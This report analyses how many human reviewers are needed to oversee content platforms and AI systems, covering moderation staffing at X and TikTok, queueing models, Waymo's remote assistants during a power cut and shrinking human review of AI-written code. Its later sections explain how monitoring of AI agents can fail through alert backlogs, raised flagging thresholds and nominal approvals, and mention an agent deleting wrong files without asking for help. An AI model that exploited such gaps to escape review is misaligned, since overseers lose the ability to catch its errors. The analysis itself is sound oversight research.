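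Other platforms' software looks much better when measured by accuracy than by recall. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% but a recall of 52%. YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% for users' content and a recall of 0.15%. Accuracy can be high while recall is low because most posts are harmless. If 1% of posts break the rules, software that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. The platforms may calculate recall differently, so the figures don't show that TikTok's software is better than Facebook's. By Facebook's own figures, though, it still needs something besides software to find about half of the violations.

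The 97.6% figure measures wrongful decisions. If the rate applies to all of the roughly 105 million automated removals in that half-year, about 2.5 million were wrong. Users have to notice and appeal against these mistakes, or moderators have to find them in checks, which offsets some of the work that automation saves. The figure doesn't show how serious the mistakes were or whether they were concentrated in particular languages. TikTok broke its metrics down by country, although the template requires a breakdown by language.

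Comparisons over time need the same care as the staffing figures. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gave an accuracy of 99.2% and 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025. Six months later, the figures were 97.6% and 112 million, but Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* notes that the new total included comments for the first time. The figures suggest that the error rate tripled and removals per moderator grew fivefold. Adding millions of short comments could change both the number of removals and the error rate without any change in how TikTok moderates videos.

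The amount of harmful content that users still see would be better evidence. The template already requires some measure of this, such as the share of all views that go to rule-breaking content and, where applicable, an estimate of how many views such content gets before the platform acts. If these figures came from random samples that people had checked, and stayed level in each language while the workforce shrank by 41%, TikTok would have a good case that software had replaced its moderators.

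## How much of the workload reviewers can reach

To work out how many posts a given staff can check, Tonneau and colleagues used this formula in their simulation of hate speech moderation on Twitter:

items reviewed per day = moderators × reviews per hour × hours per day ÷ reviewers per item

Dividing the result by the number of posts per day gives the share of posts that people can review. The study also estimates coverage and *exposure avoided*. Coverage here means the share of hateful posts that reach a reviewer. Exposure avoided is the share of engagement with hateful posts (likes, replies, retweets and quotes) that moderators would prevent by reviewing those posts in time.

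A team that reviews 1% of all posts might cover 30% of the hateful ones if software picks them well, and avoid 60% of the exposure if it also picks the popular ones. (These percentages are invented.)

### German posts on Twitter

X's *DSA Transparency Report 2023* (2023) lists 81 moderators with professional proficiency in German. Tonneau and colleagues assume that 31% of moderators' work concerns hate speech, which is the equivalent of 25 people working on it full-time. If each reviews 100 posts an hour for eight hours, they complete about 20,100 reviews a day. The study assumes that three people review each post, so these reviews cover about 6,700 posts. With one reviewer per post, they would cover about 20,100.

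Both figures treat the 25 as working every day of the year. If each works 235 days, the second figure falls to about 4,300.

To turn these numbers into shares, we need the number of German posts. For *Just Another Day on Twitter*, Pfeffer, Matter and colleagues (2023) collected all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022. Just over half were retweets, which don't need separate review. About 0.7% of the rest, or roughly 1.3 million posts, were in German. The team could review 1.6% of German posts with one reviewer per post, 0.5% with three, and 0.3% with three after allowing for days off.

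Reviewing half a percent of posts could be enough to cover the hateful ones, because they are rare. The study found 74 hateful posts in a random sample of 30,000 German ones, which suggests about 3,200 that day. Even with three reviewers per post, the team could review twice that many, so its main problem is finding the hateful posts.

X says its moderators work on reports from all over the world, although Zhong, in *Report shows that Twitter only has a handful of moderators for languages*, describes them as moderators for the EU. The 1.3 million German posts also come from all over the world, so the two figures cover the same area. The team also provides 24-hour coverage, so if 25 people each worked eight hours every day, an average of about eight would be on duty at a time, or five after accounting for days off.

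### How many hateful posts stayed online

The simulation is the second half of the study. In the first half, Tonneau and colleagues measured what Twitter did about hate speech, using posts from the same day in September 2022. They covered eight languages and, separately, four countries where most tweets were in English. For each of these 12 groups, they drew 30,000 posts at random and another 15,000 in a sample favouring posts that got a lot of engagement in their first ten minutes, for a total of 540,000. Three native speakers labelled each post according to Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct, and the study used the majority label.

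Hateful posts made up 0.29% of the random samples on average across the eight languages. Five months later, 80% of the hateful posts were still available.

Twitter may have removed far fewer than the remaining 20% of hateful posts. About 9% disappeared because Twitter had suspended the accounts that posted them. The other 12% were deleted individually, and the data don't show whether Twitter or the user deleted them.

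A shortage of moderators can't fully explain this. In the same samples, 56% of scams and 50% of posts with adult content had disappeared, mostly because Twitter had suspended the accounts. Many such accounts are automated, which makes them easier for software to catch, but about three quarters of the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for signs of automation and other features of the accounts. Twitter also wasn't prioritizing the worst cases. Violent hate disappeared at the same rate as other hate, and posts that all three native speakers had called hateful were no more likely to disappear than posts that only one had.

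Elon Musk bought Twitter about a month into the five-month period and later cut its moderation staff. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the low removal rate mostly to the team in place before the purchase, because most removals probably happen within weeks of posting.

### Software that classifies badly but ranks well

Software that is bad at deciding whether a post is hateful can still be good at moving hateful posts towards the top of a list. Perspective API, a commercial service that scores how toxic a text is, produced the best rankings in all eight languages. The researchers measured the rankings by *average precision*, which is calculated by finding, for each hateful post, the share of hateful posts among those ranked at or above it, and averaging these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and Perspective API scored 0.31 for French, 0.12 for German and 0.02 for Turkish.

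A score of 0.12 is far better than a random order, which would score about 0.0025 for German. In the simulation, the reported German staff reach about 25% of the hateful posts by reading the top 0.5% of the list. About 800 of the 6,700 posts they review are hateful, compared with 17 if they picked posts at random.

The software can't simply remove everything it flags, because it would take down seven acceptable posts for every hateful one. Many of the 5,900 false alarms are insults that don't target a protected group, or posts that quote hate speech rather than express it. A person can usually distinguish these posts from hate speech.

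Reviewers find less hate the further they go down the list. *HateDay* (2024), an earlier paper from the same project, found that reviewing the top 1% of posts catches only 20–40% of the hate in most languages and countries. For German, raising coverage from 25% to 80% would take about 12 times as many moderators (calculated from the study's costs and wages), because the remaining hateful posts are spread among many more harmless ones.

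### How many moderators it would take

To estimate exposure avoided, the simulation ranks posts by a score that combines predicted harm and reach:

score = predicted hatefulness × log(1 + engagement in the first ten minutes)

The logarithm keeps a few viral posts from dominating the ranking. Suppose one post has a hatefulness of 0.9 and three interactions, and another has a hatefulness of 0.5 and 100 interactions. With natural logarithms, the first scores 1.2 and the second 2.3, so moderators see the post with 100 interactions first. Without the logarithm, its score would be almost 19 times that of the other post.

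With the staff X reported, moderators would prevent an average of 24.5% of exposure across the six languages for which it gave numbers. The reduction would be meaningful for English, French and German and close to zero for Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

The simulation estimates how much the staff could cover if they worked through a ranked list, which is about 1% for Spanish and 25% for German. On Twitter, 18% of the hateful Spanish posts and 16% of the German ones actually disappeared.

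The next table shows how many moderators it would take to reach 80% in all eight languages. (The numbers are from Tonneau and colleagues. Costs are a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue, $5.08 billion.)

| Reviewers per post | Posts per hour | Moderators to avoid 80% of exposure | Cost | Moderators to cover 80% of hateful posts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 7,222 | 2.6% | 8,885 | 5.5% |
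| 1 | 150 | 4,814 | 1.8% | 5,923 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 200 | 3,611 | 1.3% | 4,442 | 2.8% |
| 3 | 100 | 21,665 | 7.9% | 26,654 | 16.6% |
| 3 | 150 | 14,443 | 5.3% | 17,769 | 11.1% |
| 3 | 200 | 10,832 | 4.0% | 13,327 | 8.3% |

The figures of 7,222 and 21,665 moderators count positions. At 1.55 employees per position, filling them would take about 11,200 and 33,600 people respectively, working only on hate speech, while X's whole team had 2,294.

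A researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory told Zhong in 2023 that there was no data on the right ratio of moderators to users or on a reasonable workload for moderators. In the table, the staffing requirement for the same number of users varies by a factor of seven, depending on the target, the number of reviewers per post and their speed.

### Why selection matters as much as staff

There were about 225,000 hateful posts that day in the eight languages. If software could pick out exactly those posts, about 840 moderators could review each one three times (224,963 × 3 ÷ 800). With the software the study tested, covering 80% of them takes 26,654 moderators, about 40 times as many as perfect selection would need for the same coverage. No plausible change in working hours or review speed would affect staffing that much.

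Arabic and Turkish have some of the worst rankings, and Tonneau and colleagues say the two languages account for much of the total cost. A company with a fixed budget for Turkish might therefore prevent more harm by paying people to label posts and improve the software than by hiring them as moderators. Either way, the company would need to find people who know Turkish well.

Reach also varies greatly between hateful posts. The top 11% draw 80% of the engagement with hate, and two thirds of hateful posts get no engagement in their first ten minutes. Moderators can therefore prevent much of the exposure to hate while missing most of the hateful posts. The top 1% seem to draw about half of the engagement, but this figure is imprecise because it is based on only seven posts.

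Across all eight languages, avoiding 80% of exposure costs about half as much as covering 80% of hateful posts. Most of the saving comes from English, where the cost falls from 8.2% of revenue to 1.3%. In German, avoiding 80% of exposure costs more, at $20.7 million a year compared with $13.6 million for covering 80% of hateful posts. The coverage estimates rest on only 58 hateful posts in English and 74 in German, so chance could explain much of these differences. Still, a platform should test whether ranking by reach saves work in a given language before relying on it.

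Ranking by reach also gives a post with no early engagement a score of zero, however hateful it is, and puts it at the bottom of the list. This hardly matters for most such posts, because few people see them. But a death threat in a reply to one person can terrify that person without getting any likes, and exposure avoided doesn't measure that harm.

A platform could reserve some reviewing time for likely threats, whatever their reach, and rank everything else by harm and reach. The queue of likely threats would be fairly small if the software could recognise them, since only about 11,000 of the 225,000 hateful posts were violent.

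### Costs and fines

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that substantial reductions in exposure are affordable, and compare their cost with the largest fines regulators can impose. Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, and the DSA allows up to 6%. Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which the DSA has largely replaced, capped fines at €50 million, or about $52.5 million in 2022.

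With three reviewers per post, avoiding 80% of exposure in all eight languages would cost 7.9% of revenue, which is below the British maximum but above the European one. No single regulator is responsible for all eight languages, so the costs for individual languages are a fairer comparison. English would cost 1.3% of revenue, French and German together 0.8%, and German alone $20.7 million (confidence interval $8 million to $30 million).

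The total cost depends heavily on wages. The study starts from $20 an hour for English and adjusts it for local prices, which gives $15.15 for German and $4.53 for Arabic, based on Egypt. The estimate of 7.9% of revenue corresponds to an average wage of about $6.30 an hour. If everyone earned $20, the same moderators would cost about 25% of revenue. All the estimates leave out management, training and software.

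The maximum fines are large enough to make neglect more expensive than moderation, but actual fines have been much smaller. Under the Network Enforcement Act, Germany fined Facebook €2 million for under-reporting complaints and Telegram about €5 million for lacking reporting channels and a legal representative. Neither fine was for leaving hate speech online. The first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for breaking transparency rules.

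Moderators also cost money every year, so a company that cared only about fines would save money by leaving German hate speech online unless it expected to pay the maximum fine more than once every two and a half years (52.5 ÷ 20.7).

But companies have other reasons to moderate. Zhong reports that IBM suspended its advertising on X in 2023 after a campaign group found its ads next to white nationalist posts, and that Apple, Disney and others also paused theirs.

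### Testing the assumptions

Several of the study's assumptions change how many posts the 81 German speakers could review. The table changes one at a time.

| Change to the German example | Posts reviewed per day | Share of German posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,700 | 0.5% |
| 235 working days a year instead of 365 | 4,300 | 0.3% |
| 7% of the work concerns hate speech instead of 31% | 1,500 | 0.1% |
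| 200 posts an hour instead of 100 | 13,400 | 1.0% |
| One reviewer per post instead of three | 20,100 | 1.6% |

With both unfavourable changes, the team reviews about 900 posts a day, and with both favourable ones, about 40,200. The number of German speakers is 81 in either case.

Treating a staff count as people on duty every day makes the estimate too high. Applying the 31% share from 2024 to staff from 2023 probably does too. In the EU between 5 and 23 September 2023, X's moderators removed 25,643 posts, of which 1,724 (7%) broke the rules on hateful conduct. X often limits the reach of such posts instead of removing them. Even if every post that moderators limited had been hateful, including them would raise the share to about 28% (scaled from the eight weeks for which X reports the number of limited posts). These are shares of decisions, though, and hate speech could take up a larger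 share of moderators' time if it is harder to judge than other content, such as nudity.

By contrast, a company would reach more posts than Tonneau and colleagues estimate if its reviewers worked faster than assumed or if it used only one reviewer per post.

In the English example, the staff count is probably too high. X lists all 2,294 of its moderators as proficient in English, but some of them presumably spend their time on languages that the European report doesn't list, such as Japanese, which made up 21% of original posts. If the simulation uses the full 2,294, it overestimates how much English hate speech the staff could reach.

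Three quarters of the posts that X's moderators removed in the EU in those eight weeks (calculated from the report) reached them through user reports, so moderators also don't simply work down a ranked list. This could bias the result in either direction. Users may report hateful posts that software ranks too low, but moderators also spend time on reports of posts that are fine.

#### Reviewing posts soon enough

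The simulation overestimates avoided exposure because it assumes that moderators act before people see a post. It even counts engagement from the first ten minutes as avoided, although the ranking needs those ten minutes of data before moderators can start reviewing.

*The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) tracked how quickly tweets collect views. On average, views per second peaked 72 seconds after posting. A typical tweet had about 27% of its first day's views after 20 minutes (calculated from the median increase) and half after about 80 minutes. If hateful posts follow the same pattern, the 24.5% of exposure avoided falls to about 18% when moderators remove them after 20 minutes, and to 12% after 80 minutes. Widely shared posts may keep spreading for longer, so removing them late would prevent more exposure.

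Posts also arrive unevenly. In Pfeffer and colleagues' one-day dataset, the busiest minute had 67% more tweets than the average minute. The volume in a single language probably varies more, because its speakers tend to sleep at the same time. A team with just enough people for the average volume will fall behind in the evening, when the delay affects the most readers.

#### Old posts and missing pictures

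The posts are from September 2022, before the cuts at Twitter, and the staff count is from after them. The simulation therefore probably underestimates what Twitter's moderators could have reached in 2022. It may overestimate what they could reach in later years, since Social Media Today's *Does X now have a lot fewer moderators than other apps* gives a lower count of 1,849. The amount of hate speech and the way it spreads have probably changed too, but posts from a single day can't show in which direction.

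The study's simulation ranked posts with older tools, so it may underestimate how much the same staff could cover today with a newer model that scores each post. The researchers also tested GPT-5.1, a large language model, but they only asked it whether each post was hateful, and yes-or-no answers can't put posts in order.

The study covered only text, so it misses hate in pictures and videos and underestimates the reviewers' workload. The one-day dataset had about six videos for every 100 tweets. If six in every 100 reviewed posts included a one-minute video, the average review would take about 40 seconds instead of 36, and the team would review about 9% fewer posts.

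#### Reviewers who make mistakes

The simulation treats every hateful post that moderators review as removed, which again overstates the exposure avoided. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the exposure avoided falls from the target of 80% to 64% with one reviewer per post, or to 72% with a majority vote of three. Using three reviewers instead of one would raise the number of moderators from 7,222 to 21,665 but avoid only eight percentage points more exposure.

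The case for three reviewers is stronger when we also count the acceptable posts that moderators remove by mistake. Coverage and exposure avoided both leave these out. Of the 6,700 German posts at the top of the list, about 5,900 are acceptable. With one reviewer per post, moderators would remove about 640 hateful posts and 1,180 acceptable ones. With three, they would remove about 720 hateful posts and 610 acceptable ones.

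## How many AI systems one person can oversee

Content moderators review what users post, while people who oversee AI systems handle work that the systems generate. This work includes requests for help, actions that need approval, alerts from monitoring software and finished work. It can grow without any new users, because one employee can start fifty AI agents in an afternoon and each agent may produce more for people to review after the next software update.

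The number of systems one person can oversee depends on how often each system needs a person to step in, how long the person takes, and what happens while the system waits for them.

### Approval, later review and standby

With *approval before action*, an agent waits for a person to allow or refuse a step, such as a payment. Capacity is naturally measured as the number of requests people can decide in an hour. When requests arrive faster than that, agents are left waiting, or people start approving requests they haven't read.

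With *review afterwards*, a person checks finished work or a record that software has flagged. The useful figures are the share of items people review and how long items wait. Work continues when reviewers fall behind, so the backlog grows or more work goes unchecked, and any harm continues in the meantime.

With *standby intervention*, someone is ready to step in when needed. It is measured in positions, meaning seats that are always occupied, and in response time. Aurora (2026), which develops driverless trucks, staffs its remote assistance day and night in 12-hour shifts, and its specialists alternate between three and four shifts a week. That averages 42 hours a week, so keeping one seat occupied around the clock takes four employees, not counting cover for leave and breaks. Counting interventions may make an operator who handles two incidents in a night look idle, even though the company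 is paying them to be available.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers have a measure for the number of robots one operator can handle, called *fan-out*. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on controlling swarms of robots, credits it to Olsen and Goodrich (2003). The definition, for which the paper cites Crandall and colleagues (2005), uses two times:

- *Neglect time* is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum.
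- *Interaction time* is how long the operator needs to deal with the robot once.

After dealing with one robot, the operator is free until its neglect time runs out. In that time she can deal with as many other robots as there are interaction times in the neglect time. Adding the original robot gives

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If an AI agent can safely run for nine minutes and then needs a one-minute decision, one person can handle ten such agents. This number, called the fan-out, rises to 19 if the time an agent can run alone (the neglect time) doubles to 18 minutes, or if the time each decision takes (the interaction time) halves to 30 seconds. Halving the interaction time is much easier, because a person can do it by reading half as much.

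The inverse of fan-out is the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up, which *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (2020) calls *robot attention demand*. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) measured a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't. A robot therefore took up 43% of the operator's time if it could plan and 60% if it couldn't. Planning reduced the demand on the operator, but not enough for one person to manage three robots.

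Interaction time includes the time an operator needs to understand the situation. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone fleets, added five seconds for this to the 33 seconds that pilots spent on manual control. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. At 38 seconds per interaction, one pilot could handle about seven drones (263 ÷ 38). Someone returning to an AI agent's half-finished legal analysis would probably need far more than five seconds to catch up.

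Neglect time is harder to measure for AI agents. It should reflect how long a mistake could continue before it became seriously harmful or irreversible, which for some actions is a few seconds. The time between an agent's requests for help is easier to record, but an agent that is deleting the wrong files may never ask for help, and its fan-out would then be overstated.

Operators can also give one command to several robots at once, which *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes as a way to raise fan-out. A person overseeing AI agents could likewise allow all of them to read a certain database instead of approving each request. This saves a lot of time, but a bad decision then applies to every agent.

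### Why fan-out is too high a target

The formula assumes that each agent needs help just as the operator becomes free. Real requests come in clumps, so some agents wait even when the operator has time for all of them on average.

The table shows what happens to the agents from the example if their timing is random. (Calculated with a standard queueing model, in which running times vary randomly around nine minutes and decisions around one minute.)

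| Agents per operator | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for a decision | Agents running at an average moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 0.5 minutes | 4.3 |
| 10 | 83% | 2 minutes | 7.5 |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 10 minutes | 9.0 |

At the full fan-out of ten agents, a quarter are idle at any moment. Adding another ten increases the work done by only 20%.

Experiments with people have found a similar plateau. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood had users direct simulated robots in a search task and found diminishing returns beyond about eight robots. Other work cited in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* puts the number of robots an operator can command at eight to twelve. These limits depend on the task, and *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* found no plateau in some tasks, so they are weak evidence of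 how many coding agents an engineer can supervise.

An agent that is waiting for approval sends no further requests, which keeps the queue from growing forever. Alerts about agents that keep running have no such limit. For these, the important figure is *utilisation*, the reviewer-hours that the workload needs divided by the reviewer-hours available:

utilisation = alerts per hour × hours per alert ÷ reviewers on duty

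With one reviewer and random arrivals, the simplest queueing model gives

average wait = average review time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

The next table applies this to reviews that take an average of five minutes.

| Utilisation | Average wait before review |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 45 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| 99% | 8 hours 15 minutes |

The wait grows so sharply because a reviewer can only catch up in spare time. At 90% utilisation, a reviewer has six spare minutes an hour, so ten minutes of extra work takes 100 minutes to clear on average. At 99%, it takes almost 17 hours. Above 100%, the queue grows for as long as alerts keep coming at that rate.

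A larger team can work closer to full capacity. When ten reviewers share one queue at 90% utilisation, an alert waits about three minutes on average, compared with 45 minutes for a lone reviewer who is equally busy. The team loses part of this advantage if only two of the ten can handle a particular kind of alert.

Both models assume that requests arrive independently, but a single event can make many machines need help at the same time.

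### Waymo's 70 assistants

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published some of the figures needed for this kind of calculation. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, its software can send a request to a pool of remote assistants. An assistant might suggest a path around an obstacle, and the software can use or reject the suggestion. The assistants don't watch the cars between requests or drive them remotely.

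Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026. The company's fleet of 3,000 cars drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week.

Dividing the 3,000 cars by the 70 assistants gives about 43 cars each, but this isn't a measured fan-out. The fleet includes any cars that are charging or under repair, and the ratio doesn't measure how busy the assistants are. The number of rides is a better guide to their workload. With 70 assistants on duty at all times, they work a total of 11,760 hours a week, so they can spend at most about 1 minute 46 seconds per ride on average, and less if they have any breaks or spare time.

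The figure of 70 also counts positions rather than employees. At the earlier estimate of 4.7 employees per round-the-clock position, Waymo would need about 330 people to fill them. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, published when the fleet had grown to over 3,800 cars, treated the figure as a headcount, claiming that Waymo "employs only 70 remote assistant agents".

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that develop self-driving vehicles how often their cars need human help. All seven refused to answer, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office. The report argues that the public needs this rate to know how autonomous the cars are.

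Waymo told Senator Markey that the raw number of requests is irrelevant to how well its software drives, because the software resolves the vast majority of them before an assistant answers. May Mobility told him that companies' figures could mislead because they measure these things differently. Both are fair objections to ranking companies by their requests. Someone assessing Waymo's capacity would instead want to know how many requests take up an assistant's time, and for how long. Waymo must have this data, since it records requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing. It withheld its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential business information.

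The senator's report also compares *latency*, the time a signal takes to travel between car and assistant. Waymo's median is about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those in the Philippines. This delay would matter a great deal if the assistants were steering, but they give the cars advice instead. A car can wait far longer than this for an assistant to be free, as happened with Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

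### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a human assistant before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day and a spike in these requests created a backlog.

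Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a more detailed account. The first lights went out around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and assistants took longer than usual to respond. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96% of these the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

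SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Only 829 cars were in the area, so this must be a count of stops. SFCTA also reports that staff had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, and that at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes.

People also had to wait. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that city dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and that someone spent 53 minutes on hold. The same cause can thus overload two of a company's queues, one of cars and one of people trying to get the cars moved.

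Waymo hasn't said how many requests it received, but an example shows how a team that is large enough on average can fail. Suppose 70 assistants each take a minute per request, so together they can answer 4,200 an hour. (Apart from the 70, these numbers are invented.)

| | Ordinary hour | Hour of the power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 2,520 | 4,620 |
| Utilisation | 60% | 110% |
| Requests left over at the end of the hour | Almost none | 420 |
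| Wait for a request sent at the end of the hour | Almost none | 6 minutes |

If all the other hours are ordinary, utilisation averages 62% over the day. Someone who saw only that figure would conclude that the company had plenty of assistants, even though cars were blocking junctions for six minutes at a time.

Each request may also take longer in a real emergency. Writing about the images from that Saturday, Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have to free certain cars before the rest could move. Assistants who deal with each car separately could find this difficult. Utilisation then rises both because there are more requests and because each takes longer.

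### Preparing for a peak

Holding utilisation at 80% during the power cut in the example would take 96 assistants instead of 70. Keeping the extra 26 on duty all year would take about 120 more employees, who would have little to do on most days. A company can keep some trained staff on call instead, but they need time to log in.

Another option is to reduce the workload. Waymo told the commission that it can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives its cars more context so that they make fewer requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo director said that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

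Letting cars pass dark traffic lights without asking for confirmation costs much less than hiring more assistants, but it removes a human check in the unusual conditions for which Waymo introduced it. Waymo says it added the confirmations out of caution in its early days and that its cars handled the vast majority of dark lights correctly. If assistants nearly always told the cars to go ahead, little is lost by dropping the request. Waymo's account of the power cut doesn't include how often assistants told a car to wait.

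A company can also limit the number of machines. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors in real time how busy its operators are. If necessary, it brings in more operators, transfers work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. This works even for unforeseen surges, provided the company acts quickly. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the surge in requests, and has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights.

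How much spare capacity a company needs also depends on what its machines do while they wait. Aurora says that if nobody answers a truck's request, the truck performs a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A ten-minute wait there delays the truck, but a vehicle that stops for ten minutes in the middle of a junction can hold up an ambulance. Similarly, an AI agent that pauses before making a payment usually just delays the payment, but one that pauses halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system may leave them unusable until somebody answers.

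### Twice as much code to review

Software companies provide the best data on what happens when AI systems produce more work than people can check. Programmers usually submit each change as a *pull request*, a proposal that colleagues can review before it is merged into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. AI wrote almost none of them at the start of that period and about 90% at the end.

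| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Total pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| Developers acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
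| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. Pull requests per reviewer also doubled, but that figure understates the added work because the changes got longer. If the average length of a change grew as much as the median, lines of code per reviewer rose to about 3.5 times their earlier level.

People reviewed more pull requests than before, but a smaller share of the total. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were 310 in April 2026, so the number with a human review rose from 89 to about 211, while the number without one rose from 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. This calculation assumes that the percentages and the totals start from the same months. The company could have truthfully announced that its staff were reviewing more than twice as many changes as before AI, even though the number of unreviewed changes had grown much faster.

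Much of the additional review was also brief. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without a comment roughly doubled. A reviewer can read a pull request carefully and approve it without commenting, so this doesn't prove that reviewers had stopped looking.

After adjusting for size, AI-written code changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month. He and colleagues think this understates the effect, because late in the study the company began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval.

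Quality didn't visibly suffer. *Reverts*, pull requests that undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. In the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes was merged, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

He and colleagues take the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality after the company's human review fell by 21 percentage points. The results don't establish that the lost review was a waste of time, because reverts don't capture security holes, outages or code that is hard to maintain. Researchers in the Swedish breast-screening trial could count the cancers that screening had missed. The equivalent here would be to trace later failures back to the changes that caused them and count how many of those changes had no human review.

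The company was also unusually well placed to benefit from AI, because it had many new projects and no limit on spending for AI tools. Other companies may not see their output double, so they may not have the same trouble with reviews.

### Review of AI-written code elsewhere

Studies of public code also find that much AI-written work gets no visible human review, though the rates vary widely. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review activity for 61% of the pull requests that AI agents submitted to popular projects. Agents wrote 72% of the comments that were made. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

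These shares probably overstate how much code nobody looked at. A project's maintainer can read a change and merge it without commenting, as *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* acknowledges.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) is more relevant to AI companies because it covers public code from 179 prominent AI developers and 45 larger organisations with notable AI projects. The share of pull requests formally reviewed by someone other than the author stayed at about 80% for changes without signs of AI, and was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-written changes. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a minority of very active contributors may account for it.

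The review rate was much lower for what the study calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once. It fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Part of the drop came from changes in which projects were active, since the typical rate was 40% among projects active throughout. Fleet operators also had less review than others before AI agents came into use, so agents can't fully explain the gap.

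Public code may not be typical of what these companies do internally, where the most sensitive work takes place.

### How many people 30,000 agents would need

An AI company that runs agents internally can have software read all their records and pass the suspicious ones to people. Announcing how many agents it runs then reveals about as much as a platform's number of users. The table shows three ways to oversee 30,000 agents that run around the clock. (The rates are invented. Reviewers are busy 75% of the time, and each round-the-clock seat takes six employees, as in the earlier table.)

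| Method | Items per hour | Time per item | Reviewers on duty | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves a step after every 30 minutes of an agent's work | 58,000 | 1 minute | 1,290 | 7,700 |
| Software flags one record per 100 agent-hours | 300 | 6 minutes | 40 | 240 |
| Software flags one record per 1,000 agent-hours | 30 | 6 minutes | 4 | 24 |

Approval takes over 300 times as many people as the lightest form of monitoring. That explains the appeal of monitoring, but it offers less protection, because an alert may arrive after the damage, whereas a person who refuses a step prevents it. Alerts can also pile up. If one bad software update caused 1,000 alerts in an hour, four reviewers would need 25 hours to handle them.

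To assess such a system, an outsider would need to know how many alerts there are, how long each takes to handle, how many people are on duty at different hours and how long the slowest responses take. An average response time can hide the serious delays, which are likely to occur during a surge, when many agents are doing the same wrong thing.

Like a platform, the company could also shrink the queue by raising the threshold for flagging. That alone could move the company from the second row to the third, with a tenth of the staff, without making the agents any safer. People would have to read some unflagged records to find out what the software misses. Checking a random one in every 1,000 agent-hours, at six minutes each, would require another four reviewers on duty, as many as the alerts require.

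## Whether a human review is a real check

The staffing estimates for monitoring 30,000 agents assume that whoever reads an alert will notice what is wrong. Often the only evidence is a log entry showing that someone opened the item and clicked "approve". A review is effective only if the reviewer would have stopped a faulty item, but the log entry looks the same either way.

Three measures help to tell an effective review from one that merely appears in the log:

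- *Time per decision* is how long a reviewer spends on an item before deciding.
- *Override rate* is the share of an AI system's proposals that the reviewer rejects or changes.
- *Detection rate* is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. Planted errors are faulty items that a company deliberately mixes into the queue, so it knows the right answer in advance.

The main worry is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. It can occur even with simple software. In one well-documented case, the software did little more than compare two codes.

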